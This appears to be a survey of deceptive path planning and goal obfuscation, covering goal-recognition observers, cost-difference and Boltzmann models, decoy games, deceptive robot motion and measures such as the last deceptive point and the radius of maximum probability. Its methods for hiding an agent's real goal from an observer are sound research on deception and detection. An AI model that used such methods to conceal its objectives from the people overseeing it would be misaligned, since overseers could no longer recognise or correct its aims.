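# Deceptive path planning and goal obfuscation: how planning and learning agents hide where they are going

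## How an observer infers a goal from movement

Deceptive path planning is the problem of finding a route to a destination that hides the destination from an observer for as long as possible. Goal obfuscation is the broader term for making plans of any kind whose purpose is hidden from an observer. Both problems exist because purposeful movement is usually efficient, and an observer can infer the destination from an efficient route.

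*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses the example of a convoy escorting an important person to one of five possible destinations. A watcher follows the convoy and will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy is the *agent*, and the watcher, which may be a person or a program, is the *observer*. The convoy's actual destination is the *real goal*, and the other four, which the observer also considers possible, are *decoy goals*. The observer knows the map and the starting point and can see the convoy, so the planner can hide only the destination. To do that, the planner needs a model of how the observer reasons.

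### Routes, policies and rewards

Path planning treats a map as a graph in which nodes are junctions, edges are the roads that join them, and each edge has a cost, usually its length. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its edges. The *optimal cost* between two nodes is the lowest cost of any path between them, which standard search algorithms can find.

On such a graph, the result of every move is certain. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) allows for chance. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each transition. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

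A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Solving an MDP means finding a policy that collects the most discounted reward on average.

The *reward function* sets the reward for each transition. For the convoy, it might give 100 points for arriving at the embassy and deduct 1 for every kilometre driven. The reward function defines the agent's goal, as a destination does on a road map. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats hiding a goal as hiding which of several reward functions the agent follows.

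The *Q-function* gives the future reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows a given policy. At a junction, the best turn is the one with the highest Q-value, and the difference between that value and another turn's is the expected reward the agent loses by taking the other turn.

### Planning in reverse

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions, usually by assigning a probability to each candidate goal. The traditional method uses a plan library, which stores plans along with the goal each one achieves. A program finds the plan that best matches the observations and infers that the agent has that plan's goal. According to *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), Kautz and Allen formalised the problem in 1986 without accounting for uncertainty, and Charniak and Goldman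 were among those who soon made it probabilistic. Someone still has to write or collect the plans, which is hard for navigation because there are practically endless ways to cross a city.

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009). A planner is a program that takes a goal and constructs a plan from a description of what each action does. They described their approach as planning in reverse because their recogniser took part of a plan and returned goals. For each candidate goal, they checked whether some optimal plan contained the observed actions in the observed order, and ruled the goal out if none did.

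The 2009 method works only for agents that never waste a step. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), by the same two researchers, gives the example of a walk across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F. The walker reaches E by a slightly roundabout route, so the 2009 method rules out all six goals.

Their remedy was to score each goal by running the planner twice, once for the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and once for the lowest-cost plan that does not, and taking the difference between the two costs. Six steps into the walk, reaching A costs about 11.2 with the observed steps and 8.1 without them, a difference of about 3.2. The difference for C is only 0.8, so C is more probable than A. By step 11, the method has converged on E.

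Ramírez and Geffner turn these differences into probabilities by assuming that the likelihood of an agent following a given plan to its goal falls exponentially with the plan's cost. As a simplification, which they acknowledge, they consider only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one fits the observations, the method gives those observations a probability of one half, although the other three plans would have produced different ones.

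### Why only the current position matters

Running a planner twice per goal after every new sighting is slow. Masters and Sardina showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) that most of this computation is unnecessary on a map.

They first replaced the lowest-cost route that avoids the observations with the lowest-cost route overall. The two costs are equal unless every lowest-cost route to a goal passes through the observed points. That can happen on a grid without diagonal moves, where only one shortest route leads to a goal straight ahead. The original method then gives that goal a slightly higher probability (0.342, against 0.329 for each of two other goals in their reconstruction), while the simpler one scores all three equally. This case never arose in their randomly generated problems on game maps and room layouts. On the roundabout routes they tabulated, the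 original formula took more than four times as long as the simpler one in every setting.

Their other step removes the history. Suppose the convoy set out from *s* and now stands at node *n*. The cheapest complete route to a goal *g*, given what the observer has seen, costs whatever the convoy has already spent plus the optimal cost from *n* to *g*. Subtract the optimal cost from *s* to *g*, and the result is the amount by which the convoy has departed from the best route to *g*. The money already spent is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind, so it drops out of any comparison between goals. What remains is the cost difference:

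cost difference(*g*) = optimal cost(*n*, *g*) − optimal cost(*s*, *g*)

The calculation uses only the convoy's starting and current positions. The result is usually negative for a goal the convoy has approached, and a lower number means the goal is more probable.

The result requires conditions that Masters and Sardina set out in the longer 2019 version. The observer must know where the agent started, the agent's location must capture everything relevant about its state, and the agent must have travelled the observed stretches in the order seen. Navigation on a map meets these conditions, but cooking might not, since a cook can do many of a recipe's steps in a different order.

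An observer can therefore calculate the probability of every goal at every node before anyone sets out. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat map, and suggest that airport security could use one to watch only the places where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination, instead of following people through the terminal.

### From cost differences to probabilities

The *posterior* is the observer's probability for a goal after seeing part of the agent's behaviour. In its simplest form it is a Boltzmann distribution, a formula borrowed from physics in which probability falls exponentially with cost:

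P(*g* | *n*) ∝ P(*g*) × exp(−cost difference(*g*))

Here P(*g*) is the prior, the probability of goal *g* before any movement. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the observer divides each result by the sum over all goals so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the convoy has only three possible destinations, with equal priors, and has driven 4 units by a direct road to its present junction.

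| Goal | Optimal cost from start | Optimal cost from junction | Cost difference | Departure from optimal | exp(−departure) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 10 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| Embassy | 9 | 6 | −3 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.26 |
| Hospital | 8 | 7 | −1 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.04 |

The departure is the cost difference plus the 4 units already driven. Either column gives the same probabilities, because adding 4 to every entry multiplies all three weights by the same factor. (The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) If the convoy had taken a 9-unit route to this junction, the departures would be 5, 6 and 8, but the probabilities would stay the same.

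The match is exact only for the pure exponential form. In the 2010 formula, the exponential instead gives the odds of seeing the observed actions against not seeing them, so the weight for a departure *d* is exp(−*d*) / (1 + exp(−*d*)). With that weight, the airport gets 0.61 after the direct drive and 0.70 after the detour. The ranking of the goals stays the same, and Masters and Sardina's proof concerns that ranking.

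A positive constant, β, often multiplies the cost difference and sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. In the example, the airport's probability rises to 0.88 when β is 2 and falls to 0.55 when β is 0.5. If β were zero, the movements would not change the observer's priors.

*Entropy* reduces such a distribution to one number, the observer's uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. The three goals contribute 0.355, 0.505 and 0.170, for a total of 1.03 bits. Three equally likely goals would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three goals, and certainty about one goal would give zero.

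The same observer carries over to MDPs. For each candidate reward function, Liu and colleagues add up how far the Q-value of each action the agent took fell short of the best available. This sum replaces the cost difference in the Boltzmann formula. When actions are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, it equals the departure from optimal with the sign reversed, so the two observers agree. With discounting, the terms no longer cancel exactly, so the route taken can matter again. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the observer model of the earlier method it builds on, then replaces it with a neural network that learns.

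### What the observer takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the agent is rational, in the narrow sense that it prefers short routes to its goal. β weakens this assumption but doesn't remove it. The formula also ignores how the agent reached its current position, so an agent that has zigzagged past every other gate in the terminal gets the same scores as one that walked straight to the same spot. Masters and Sardina acknowledged this limitation in 2019. A human guard might well find the zigzagging suspicious, but the formula has no term for suspicion, so a detour taken to mislead the observer only adds distance to the agent's route.

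The observer also works from a fixed list of possible goals. It assigns zero probability to any destination missing from the list, even when the agent is clearly heading there. An agent that knows the list can tell which decoys are worth approaching. This part of the set-up has hardly changed since 2009. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts the original formulation, in which a given set contains one correct goal.

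This holds even when the recogniser is a language model. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the rules of a planning problem, the candidate goals and some observed actions, and asked for a probability for each goal. It compared their answers with those of a conventional program that counts landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. When the recognisers saw whole plans, the true goal was among the program's top-ranked goals in 99 per cent of problems. The figure was 97 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, 79 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 45 per cent for GPT-4o, which did barely better than when it saw a tenth of the actions. An observer like GPT-4o would be hard to mislead by movement, but only because movement hardly affects its guesses.

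Finally, the observer does not expect deceit. Masters and Sardina call such an observer naive, and defend the assumption for a first or only encounter, since someone who watched the same agent repeatedly would adapt. Their later paper *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) describes recognisers that lower their confidence when an agent behaves oddly. If the observer is naive, the convoy's planners can also use the heat map. They can compute the posterior at every junction in advance and find the last point on a route at which the real goal is not yet the most probable one.

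### Showing the false and hiding the true

To describe how an agent can use that knowledge to deceive, the field borrowed terms from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two theorists of military deception. They defined deception as distorting perceived reality and divided it into *simulation*, showing the false, and *dissimulation*, hiding the true.

Whaley drew his categories from cases in war and magic, and also consulted counter-espionage officers, poker players and football quarterbacks, according to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991). He divided dissimulation and simulation into three forms each. The magazine *Cabinet* (2007) describes the forms of dissimulation as making the real thing invisible (masking), disguising it (repackaging) and confusing the onlooker (dazzling). Simulation can imitate something (mimicking), display a different reality (inventing) or divert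 attention (decoying). Whaley tested the scheme on an exhaustive list of magic tricks and found that every trick fit. The National Research Council noted that nobody had yet shown that independent judges would sort the tricks the same way.

One of his military examples, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) repeats, closely resembles the convoy's problem. In 1914 a German general attacked the fortress of Liège with 20,000 men drawn from five corps. Belgian intelligence learned from prisoners which corps they belonged to, concluded that all five were present in full, some 150,000 men, and withdrew the infantry screen. The evidence was genuine, but the Belgians were misled by an assumption about how armies normally move, much as the naive observer is misled by one about how travellers do.

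Path-planning researchers kept the two main categories and mostly left out the six forms, since a convoy can deceive only through its movements. Simulation makes a decoy look more probable than the real goal, and dissimulation keeps the real goal from standing out. If the convoy in the table is bound for the embassy, it is simulating, because the observer gives the airport a probability of 0.71 and the embassy 0.26. At a junction where all three departures were equal, it would be dissimulating, with each goal at one third and the entropy at its maximum of 1.58 bits. Entropy measures how unsure the observer is, not whether the observer is wrong, so the table's 1.03 bits would be the same if the convoy were going to the airport.

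## 2000 to 2016: decoys, robot motion and private plans

Masters and Sardina formalised deception for path planning in 2017. Game theorists, psychologists and roboticists had already worked on parts of the problem for years, and each group made different assumptions about the observer.

### An observer who expects deceit

*Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) does not assume a naive observer. In its game, a defender divides three units between two targets, and an attacker must strike one of them. The attacker is the observer, and does not know which target has the weaker defence. The attacker's loss is 0 if it meets no units and 1 if it meets all three. The losses for meeting one or two units lie in between and depend on the situation.

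Suppose the attacker loses 0.5 at a target defended by one unit and 0.8 at a target defended by two. Without information, the attacker can do no better than choose between the two targets at random. The defender puts two units at a randomly chosen target and one at the other, so the attacker loses 0.65 on average. Putting all three units at one target would reduce that average loss to 0.5.

Suppose the defender can now reveal one unit. Against a naive attacker, it should reveal the single unit at the weaker target, because the attacker will avoid the target where it sees a defence and attack the stronger one. An attacker who expects this trick will instead attack the target where it sees the unit. If the attacker sees only what the defender reveals, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker ignores the sighting and tosses the coin as before. In an equilibrium, neither player can do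 better by changing strategy alone. The cost is still 0.65, so neither side gains from the display.

The result changes when the attacker's sensors can also find camouflaged units. Suppose the sensors detect each hidden unit with probability *q* and each displayed unit with probability *p*. Hespanha and colleagues call them reliable if they are at least as likely to detect at least one of two hidden units as to detect one displayed unit, which means *p* ≤ 2*q* − *q*². If *q* is 0.5, *p* can be at most 0.75.

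When *p* is 0.6, the attacker should trust its sensors. The defender still displays the single unit, which raises the attacker's average cost from 0.61 to 0.63, still below the 0.65 for an attacker without sensors. When *p* is 0.9, the defender can do better by displaying the single unit in 62.5 per cent of games and hiding everything in the rest. The weaker target then sets off the sensors 75 per cent of the time (0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5), exactly as often as the two hidden units at the stronger one. The attacker can no longer use sightings to tell the targets apart and is back to a 50/50 guess.

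Hespanha (2006), in *Application and Value of Deception*, concluded that deception doesn't depend on human gullibility, since it appears between perfectly rational players. It does depend on what the deceiver has to give up. If the losses that one unit and two units would inflict on the attacker add up to less than 1, the defender prefers to keep all three units in one place, and then has no lone unit to display at the weaker target. Deceiving the attacker would then weaken the defence, so the defender does it less often and the sensors keep some of their value. Hespanha added that deception is possible even when nothing is hidden, if one player can't look as many moves ahead as the other. Human players exploited this limit in early chess computers.

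### Scouting a route without revealing it

*Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies* (Root, De Mot and Feron, 2005) extended the 2000 game to routes. A convoy has to cross a hostile city, and small drones scout its route first. Observers across the city report drone sightings to a headquarters, which works out how likely each road is to be on the convoy's route. If the probability for the most likely road passes a threshold, the headquarters sets an ambush there.

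The ideal defence is for the drones to fly over every road the convoy could use, in random order and directions. Root and colleagues illustrate this with two possible routes of two roads each. If the drones cover all four roads, each route has a probability of one half, and the headquarters must guess or give up the ambush.

Batteries rarely allow that much flying, so the planner they built covers all of the real route but may skip parts of the decoy roads. It cuts both into fragments of random length and divides them among the drones, each of which flies its fragments in a shuffled order. The planner generates many such plans, discards those that exceed the battery limit or bring two drones to the same junction within a minute, and ranks the rest by the correlation between a drone's position along a route and the time observers see it there. A correlation near 1 would mean that the drones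 flew the route from start to finish, which would give observers an easy clue.

In a ten-second run for two drones and a 20-kilometre route, the planner produced 665,811 plans, of which 6,279 met both limits. The best had a correlation of 0.19. Two autonomous helicopters then flew plans of this kind over a test area of 160 by 110 metres.

The flights showed that aircraft can follow such plans, but nobody tried to guess the route by watching them. The correlation also covers only one kind of clue. Since the drones always cover the whole real route, a headquarters that saw everything could rule out any route containing a road that no drone had visited. Root and colleagues' claim that even complete observations would not reveal the route therefore holds only if the drones fly over enough of the decoy roads.

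### What people do when asked to hide a destination

Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006), in *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, studied how people deceive with their movements, which none of the work above did. They gave 25 graduate students 24 sheets of paper each, showing a starting point and three circles, one of them marked as the target. On some sheets, the students had to draw the route they would normally take. On others, they had to imagine that someone was watching and reach the target without giving away which circle it was. The circles were in a line, in a line behind obstacles, around the starting point or in a triangle.

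The normal routes were nearly straight. To describe the deceptive ones, three researchers checked each drawing for 38 features, such as a U-turn, a loop around a decoy or a sudden turn. Each feature describes only part of a drawing, and one drawing could have many of them, so they are not 38 separate strategies. The researchers agreed well with one another (average reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

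Most of the deceptive routes, between 72 and 80 per cent depending on the layout, began by moving away from the target. Without obstacles, between 61 and 73 per cent went straight to a decoy first, and about two thirds or more visited both decoys. With obstacles, the share that went straight to a decoy fell to 24 per cent. One student described heading for a decoy and turning off at the last minute, which is simulation. Another tried to be as confusing as possible and described "basically doodling lines all over the place".

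Jian and colleagues compared the initial move away from the target to the way liars overcompensate, and concluded that movement can reveal deceptive intent even when people know they are being watched. But the study compared deceptive paths with nearly straight lines, which make almost any detour stand out. Outside the laboratory, people also make detours for ordinary reasons. The observer was imaginary, so the study doesn't show whether the drawings would have fooled anyone.

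Jian and colleagues acknowledged that some of the routes looked blatantly suspicious. In a companion study with 33 people, *Towards deceptive intention* (2006), most participants thought avoiding suspicion mattered more than deceiving.

### Robots that leave false trails

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, proposed two conditions for when a robot should deceive, based on a psychological theory of how people's choices affect one another. The robot's success must depend on what the other party does, and their interests must conflict. A robot hiding from soldiers who have overrun its base meets both conditions. A robot among teammates fails the second, because their interests coincide and a true signal serves everyone better.

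Wagner and Arkin scored situations on both dimensions and set a threshold for each. They reported that the rule selected pure competition and the prisoner's dilemma as occasions for deception and excluded cooperation. The thresholds call for caution, though, because Wagner and Arkin gave pure competition a dependence score of 0.5, below their own cut-off of 0.66.

They then generated 1,000 random situations, of which 19.1 per cent called for deception. A simulated robot that deceived in those cases earned significantly more than one that never did, even when a fifth of its deceptions failed. The simulation measures the benefit of successful deception, but it doesn't show that a robot can deceive, because the success rate was an input.

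Wagner and Arkin used hide-and-seek to study deception by robots. One robot hides in one of three corridors, and a second robot can search only one. Before hiding, the first robot can plant a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks. It predicts the effect of each with a Bayesian network, a model of how strongly each sign should change the second robot's belief about where the first is hiding. If heat, sound and tracks all point to the right-hand corridor, the network gives that corridor a probability of 0.93 and the other two about 0.03 each.

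False tracks don't fool a seeker that cannot see, so Wagner and Arkin created eight types of seeker, one for each combination of the three sensors. They let the hider ask zero to three yes-or-no questions about the seeker's equipment, and expected a hider that knew more about the seeker to deceive it better.

The hider fooled the seeker in 75 per cent of trials, according to a Georgia Tech press release that the blog Quiet Babylon quoted in *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart*. A seeker that chose a corridor at random would miss the hider two times out of three, so if the figure counts every miss, the improvement is small. Wagner called the results imperfect and preliminary in the release. He and Arkin had also warned that a high success rate may only mean that the seeker was weak. Their robots met once and didn't learn from experience, so the seeker couldn't discover that muddy tracks might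 be fake.

Shim and Arkin (2012), in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, used movement instead of planted evidence to deceive a rival. They modelled the behaviour on squirrels, which hide food in several places and patrol them, but visit empty caches when a rival appears. Shim reports in *Bio-inspired Robot Deception* that a simulated robot doing the same delayed the discovery of its real cache. Shim also tried the behaviour on two Pioneer robots. Arkin suggested in a Georgia Tech release that robots guarding ammunition or supplies could use it. The behaviour only gains the robot time, because a rival that keeps searching will eventually find the real cache.

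### Optimising a movement against its observer

The squirrel robot picks from a short list of places to visit, but a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles can move in countless ways, and an observer can learn something from every point along the movement. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) treated choosing a movement as an optimisation problem. They started from how people would deceive and turned this into a mathematical model that lets a robot generate deceptive motion by itself.

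The model reverses earlier work by Dragan and Srinivasa on *legible* motion, which makes a robot's goal clear as early as possible. They modelled how people infer goals from motion, then adjusted a trajectory to make the correct inference as probable as possible, as Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes. A robot reaching for the right-hand object swings out further to the right than it needs to, much as animators exaggerate a gesture.

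The observer in this model judges goals by wasted movement, much like the one that Masters and Sardina later used on maps. To deceive this observer, the robot keeps the optimiser and changes what it optimises:

- *Exaggeration* maximises the decoy's probability, averaged over the whole movement.
- *Ambiguity* minimises the average gap between the probabilities of the real goal and the decoy.
- *Switching* alternates between the two, so that first one goal and then the other looks more probable.

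The optimiser starts with an efficient trajectory. It calculates how a small shift at each point would change the score, shifts the trajectory in the direction that improves the score, and repeats.

To illustrate the difference, suppose two bottles are 4 units ahead of the robot's hand, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 to the right, so each is 5 units away. The robot wants the right-hand bottle. The observer assumes the robot prefers shorter paths and initially considers both bottles equally likely to be its goal.

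| First 2 units of movement | Probability of the real goal | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Directly towards the real goal | 0.86 | 5.0 |
| Straight ahead, between the bottles | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Directly towards the decoy | 0.14 | 6.8 |

In the last two rows, the hand then turns and goes directly to the right-hand bottle. Keeping the observer undecided adds 12 per cent to the distance here, and misleading the observer adds 37 per cent. If the hand stays on the midline until it is level with the bottles, the observer remains undecided for 4 units and the total distance rises to 7.

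Dragan and colleagues suggested that a robot that feints may be a more engaging opponent in games, and that deceptive motion could convey that a robot acts with intent. They also studied the implications of deceptive motion for human-robot interaction. The extended version, *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015), also examined the effects of repeated deception.

Repeating the deception can make it fail, because the optimiser assumes an observer who doesn't learn. A person who has watched the hand veer left and then take the right-hand bottle several times can predict the opposite of what the movement suggests, and exaggeration then reveals the goal earlier than a direct reach would. The robot could vary its strategy, but against an observer who knows how likely it is to use each strategy, it can at best make its movements useless as evidence of its goal, which is the same limit Hespanha's defender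 faces. Later researchers compared their own methods with Dragan's in user studies.

### How long an agent can go unrecognised

Deception required all these agents to take detours, plant evidence or accept a weaker defence. An agent can also hide its goal while taking an optimal path, if the optimal paths to several goals begin in the same way. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measured this with the *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. They took the observer's side and asked how to change the environment to reduce this number.

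Suppose an airport hall is a grid on which passengers move one square at a time, without diagonals. Gate A is three squares north and two east of the entrance, and gate B is three north and two west, so each is five steps away. A passenger can take three steps north before turning, and all three fit an optimal route to either gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. A barrier directly north of the entrance would force passengers to step east or west first, revealing their gate at once. The worst-case distinctiveness would fall to 0, and both gates would still be five steps away.

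To find the number without listing every path, Keren and colleagues turned the question into an ordinary planning problem. Two imaginary agents with different goals set out together, and each step they share counts slightly less toward the plan's total. The joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as their optimal routes allow, and a standard planner can find it.

The measure assumes that agents never waste a step, but a deceptive agent is willing to. In the airport, a passenger willing to take two extra steps can walk around the barrier, return to the middle of the hall and continue north. Five steps after leaving the entrance, the passenger is two squares from either gate, and an observer who allows for two wasted steps still can't tell which gate the passenger will choose. The barrier reduced the number to 0 for efficient passengers, but it remains 5 for passengers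 willing to take the extra steps. Keren and colleagues extended their method to suboptimal agents in 2015, according to Keren's slides for a 2016 talk.

They then weakened the observer in *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* (2016), which allows for sensors that fail or cost too much to install. It counts the steps an agent can take before the *observed* part of its path reveals its goal. If no camera covers the first square on either side of the airport entrance, even an efficient passenger can take one step without revealing their goal, despite the barrier. The observer can now recognize goals sooner by adding a sensor as well as by moving a wall, and the paper includes a method for choosing where to put the sensor.

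*Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (2016) looks at the same situation from the agent's side. The observer's sensors are incomplete and possibly noisy, so the same action may produce different readings, while the agent sees its surroundings perfectly. The agent keeps its goal private by following a path that, to the observer, could lead to any of several goals. The routes to those goals no longer need to overlap on the map. If one motion detector covers two corridors and gives the same reading for both, a passenger can walk down either one without lengthening the route, and the observer still cannot rule out either gate.

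## 2017: a measure of how deceptive a path is

By 2016, researchers had several ways to make an agent misleading but no common scale for comparing the results. Such a scale would show, for example, whether a convoy hides its destination better by circling a hospital before driving to the embassy or by taking a side street between the two. Masters and Sardina proposed one in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, and recent work such as *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still credits them with formalising the problem.

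Any path that ends at the real goal solves their problem, but some paths deceive better than others. Masters and Sardina measure this in three ways. *Magnitude* is the strength of the deception at a single step, *density* is higher when fewer steps reveal the real goal, and *extent* is how far the agent gets before the deception ends.

### Truthful and deceptive steps

A step is *truthful* if the observer considers the real goal more probable than every other goal. All other steps are *deceptive*, including those where the real goal and a decoy tie as most probable. If the priors are equal, the starting point is always deceptive, because all goals are equally probable there.

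A tie counts only as dissimulation. If a decoy is strictly ahead of the real goal, the step counts as both simulation and dissimulation.

Each form has its own measure of magnitude. For simulation, the magnitude is the probability of the leading decoy minus the probability of the real goal. At the junction in the earlier example, the observer gave the airport a probability of 0.71, the embassy 0.26 and the hospital 0.04. The magnitude there is 0.45 if the convoy is bound for the embassy and 0.67 if it is bound for the hospital.

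The 2017 paper measures dissimulation by entropy, but its printed formula lacks the minus sign. The formula therefore gives −1.58 for three equally likely goals and 0 when the observer is certain of the goal, so a planner that maximised it would make the observer certain. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) repeats the omission.

A step can have almost maximum entropy and still be truthful. If the observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.34 and two decoys 0.33 each, the step is truthful because the real goal is narrowly ahead, but an assassin acting on those probabilities would do little better than one choosing at random. Whether a step is truthful or deceptive depends only on how the observer ranks the goals, not on how confident the observer is. Masters and Sardina left a full treatment of the magnitude of deception to future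 work, and later planners were designed to maximise it.

### The last deceptive point

A path to the real goal must eventually become truthful, because the observer sees the agent arrive and stay there. The *last deceptive point* is the deceptive step after which every step is truthful. On some paths it is the starting point.

A path is *strongly deceptive* if every step up to the last deceptive point is deceptive. It is *weakly deceptive* if the real goal looks most likely to the observer at some earlier step but then no longer does. The difference matters if the observer may act at any moment. On a weakly deceptive path, an assassin's controller who decides during a truthful stretch will choose the right destination, even though the convoy has more deceptive steps ahead.

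A path's density is 1 divided by its number of truthful steps, so a path with 4 truthful steps has a density of 0.25 and a path with 10 has a density of 0.1. The count includes the unavoidable truthful steps at the end. Density is useful for comparing paths on the same map, but it depends on how finely the map divides the roads. Putting an extra node in the middle of every road would roughly halve a path's density without changing anything the observer sees.

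A path can meet any of these definitions without a detour, because optimal paths to different goals can overlap. A detour can also fail to hide the real goal, if the path still makes that goal look the most likely at every step.

### Why counting steps misleads

The number of steps before the last deceptive point is a poor measure of extent, as an example from Masters and Sardina shows. One path has its last deceptive point at step 312 and another at step 203. By this count, the first is more deceptive, but it still has 200 steps to go, all of them truthful, while the second has only 10. An agent could also raise the count indefinitely by circling a decoy, without getting any closer to its destination.

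They therefore ignore the distance travelled and ask how much of the necessary journey is complete:

path completion(*n*) = optimal cost(*s*, *g*) − optimal cost(*n*, *g*)

Suppose the embassy (the real goal, *g*) is 10 units from the start (*s*), and the convoy's current node (*n*) is 4 units from the embassy. The convoy's path completion is 6, whether it has driven 6 units or 60. Masters and Sardina compare this to a project plan, where progress depends on the work that remains and not on the effort wasted. The value is negative if the agent is further from its goal than when it started.

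The extent of a deception is the path completion at the last deceptive point. Liu and colleagues later measured it as the distance remaining from that point, so a smaller number is better. For the convoy, this distance determines how much warning the assassin gets. If the last deceptive point is 4 units from the embassy, the assassin has to get there before the convoy drives those 4 units.

Keren and colleagues' worst-case distinctiveness also measures how long a goal can stay hidden, but it is a property of the environment and is measured in steps. When they extended it to agents that take detours, they had to cap the length of the detour because a path with loops can be arbitrarily long, whereas path completion needs no cap.

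Masters and Sardina also noticed that redesigning an environment to expose goals can help a deceiver. With the barrier in the airport hall, a passenger bound for the western gate can step east and make the eastern gate the most probable destination from the start.

### How close to the goal deception can last

There is a distance from the real goal within which every step is truthful, whatever route the agent takes. Masters and Sardina call it the *radius of maximum probability* and derive it from three optimal costs:

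- *a*, from the start to the real goal
- *b*, from the start to a decoy
- *c*, from the real goal to the decoy

The edge of the radius must be a point where the real goal and the decoy tie, which means that their cost differences (optimal cost from that point minus optimal cost from the start) are equal. Suppose this point is on an optimal route between the two goals, at a distance *r* from the real one. Its distance from the decoy is then *c* − *r*, so:

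*r* − *a* = (*c* − *r*) − *b*

Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (*a* + *c* − *b*) / 2

No deceptive point can be closer to the real goal than *r*. An agent at a distance *d* from the real goal is at least *c* − *d* from the decoy, since otherwise there would be a shortcut between the two goals. The decoy's cost difference is therefore at least *c* − *d* − *b*. If *d* is smaller than *r*, the real goal's cost difference, *d* − *a*, is always lower than the decoy's. The argument assumes that roads cost the same in both directions, so it could fail on maps with one-way streets.

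With several decoys, the planner calculates *r* for each and takes the smallest, because a step is deceptive if even one decoy is at least as probable as the real goal. The formula printed in the 2017 paper mistakenly takes this minimum over all possible goals, including the real one. For the real goal, *c* is 0 and *b* equals *a*, so the formula would return a radius of zero on every map. Masters and Sardina exclude the real goal in their 2019 version.

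The table shows the radius for a real goal 10 units from the start and a decoy in five different places.

| Position of the decoy | Start to decoy (*b*) | Real goal to decoy (*c*) | Radius (*r*) | Greatest possible path completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the real goal | 10 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Near the real goal | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Directly beyond the real goal | 14 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| On the way to the real goal | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
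| On the opposite side of the start | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

If the first two decoys are both on the map, the smaller radius applies. The convoy can remain deceptive until it is 3 units from its destination, after covering 7 of the 10 units it must travel. With only the distant decoy, it must stop being deceptive 6 units from the destination.

A decoy near the real goal therefore lets the agent deceive for longer. The radius can never be larger than the distance between the two, so with a decoy 4 units away, the agent can always stay deceptive to within 4 units of the real goal if the map is detailed enough. Within that limit, the radius depends on the decoy's direction. When the decoy is directly beyond the real goal, every step towards one is also a step towards the other, and the observer can't rule out the decoy until the agent stops. When the decoy is on the way to the real goal, the agent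 reveals its goal as soon as it passes the decoy. A decoy on the opposite side of the start is useless, because the agent could only still be heading for it from points at least as far from the real goal as the start is.

An observer can use the same calculation. In a 2019 example with two goals 9 units apart, one 8 units from the start and the other 11, Masters and Sardina get radii of 3 and 6 respectively. A guard protecting the nearer goal could watch the access points 3 units from it and infer that anyone who comes closer is probably heading there. With five possible goals, finding one radius takes nine runs of a path planner, whereas a heat map needs runs for every location on it, so the guard could recalculate the radius whenever the terrain changed.

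Outside the radius, either the goal or the decoy may be the more likely destination. On another grid in the 2019 paper, an agent 4 units from a goal is more likely to be heading for the decoy, but an agent about 10 units away on another side is most likely to be heading for the goal. To stay hidden until it reaches the radius, a deceiver has to approach from the side where the decoy is.

The planner therefore looks for a *target node*, a deceptive node as close as possible to the calculated radius. It starts at the real goal and backs away towards the decoy. There may be no node at exactly the right distance. On the 2019 grid, for example, the formula gives 3.53, but a diagonal step takes the agent from 3.41 to 4.82 units from the real goal. The planner then uses the next deceptive node further out, so the deception ends a little sooner than the formula would allow.

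The radius also depends on the observer's priors. Masters and Sardina assume equal priors, but if the observer already favours the real goal, that goal's radius grows. It may even reach the starting point, in which case the observer suspects the right destination before the agent has moved.

### Four strategies for reaching the target node

Masters and Sardina proposed four ways to plan a path with a late last deceptive point. In all four, the agent passes through the target node and then goes straight to the real goal, since further deception is impossible after that node. They differ in how the agent gets to the target node.

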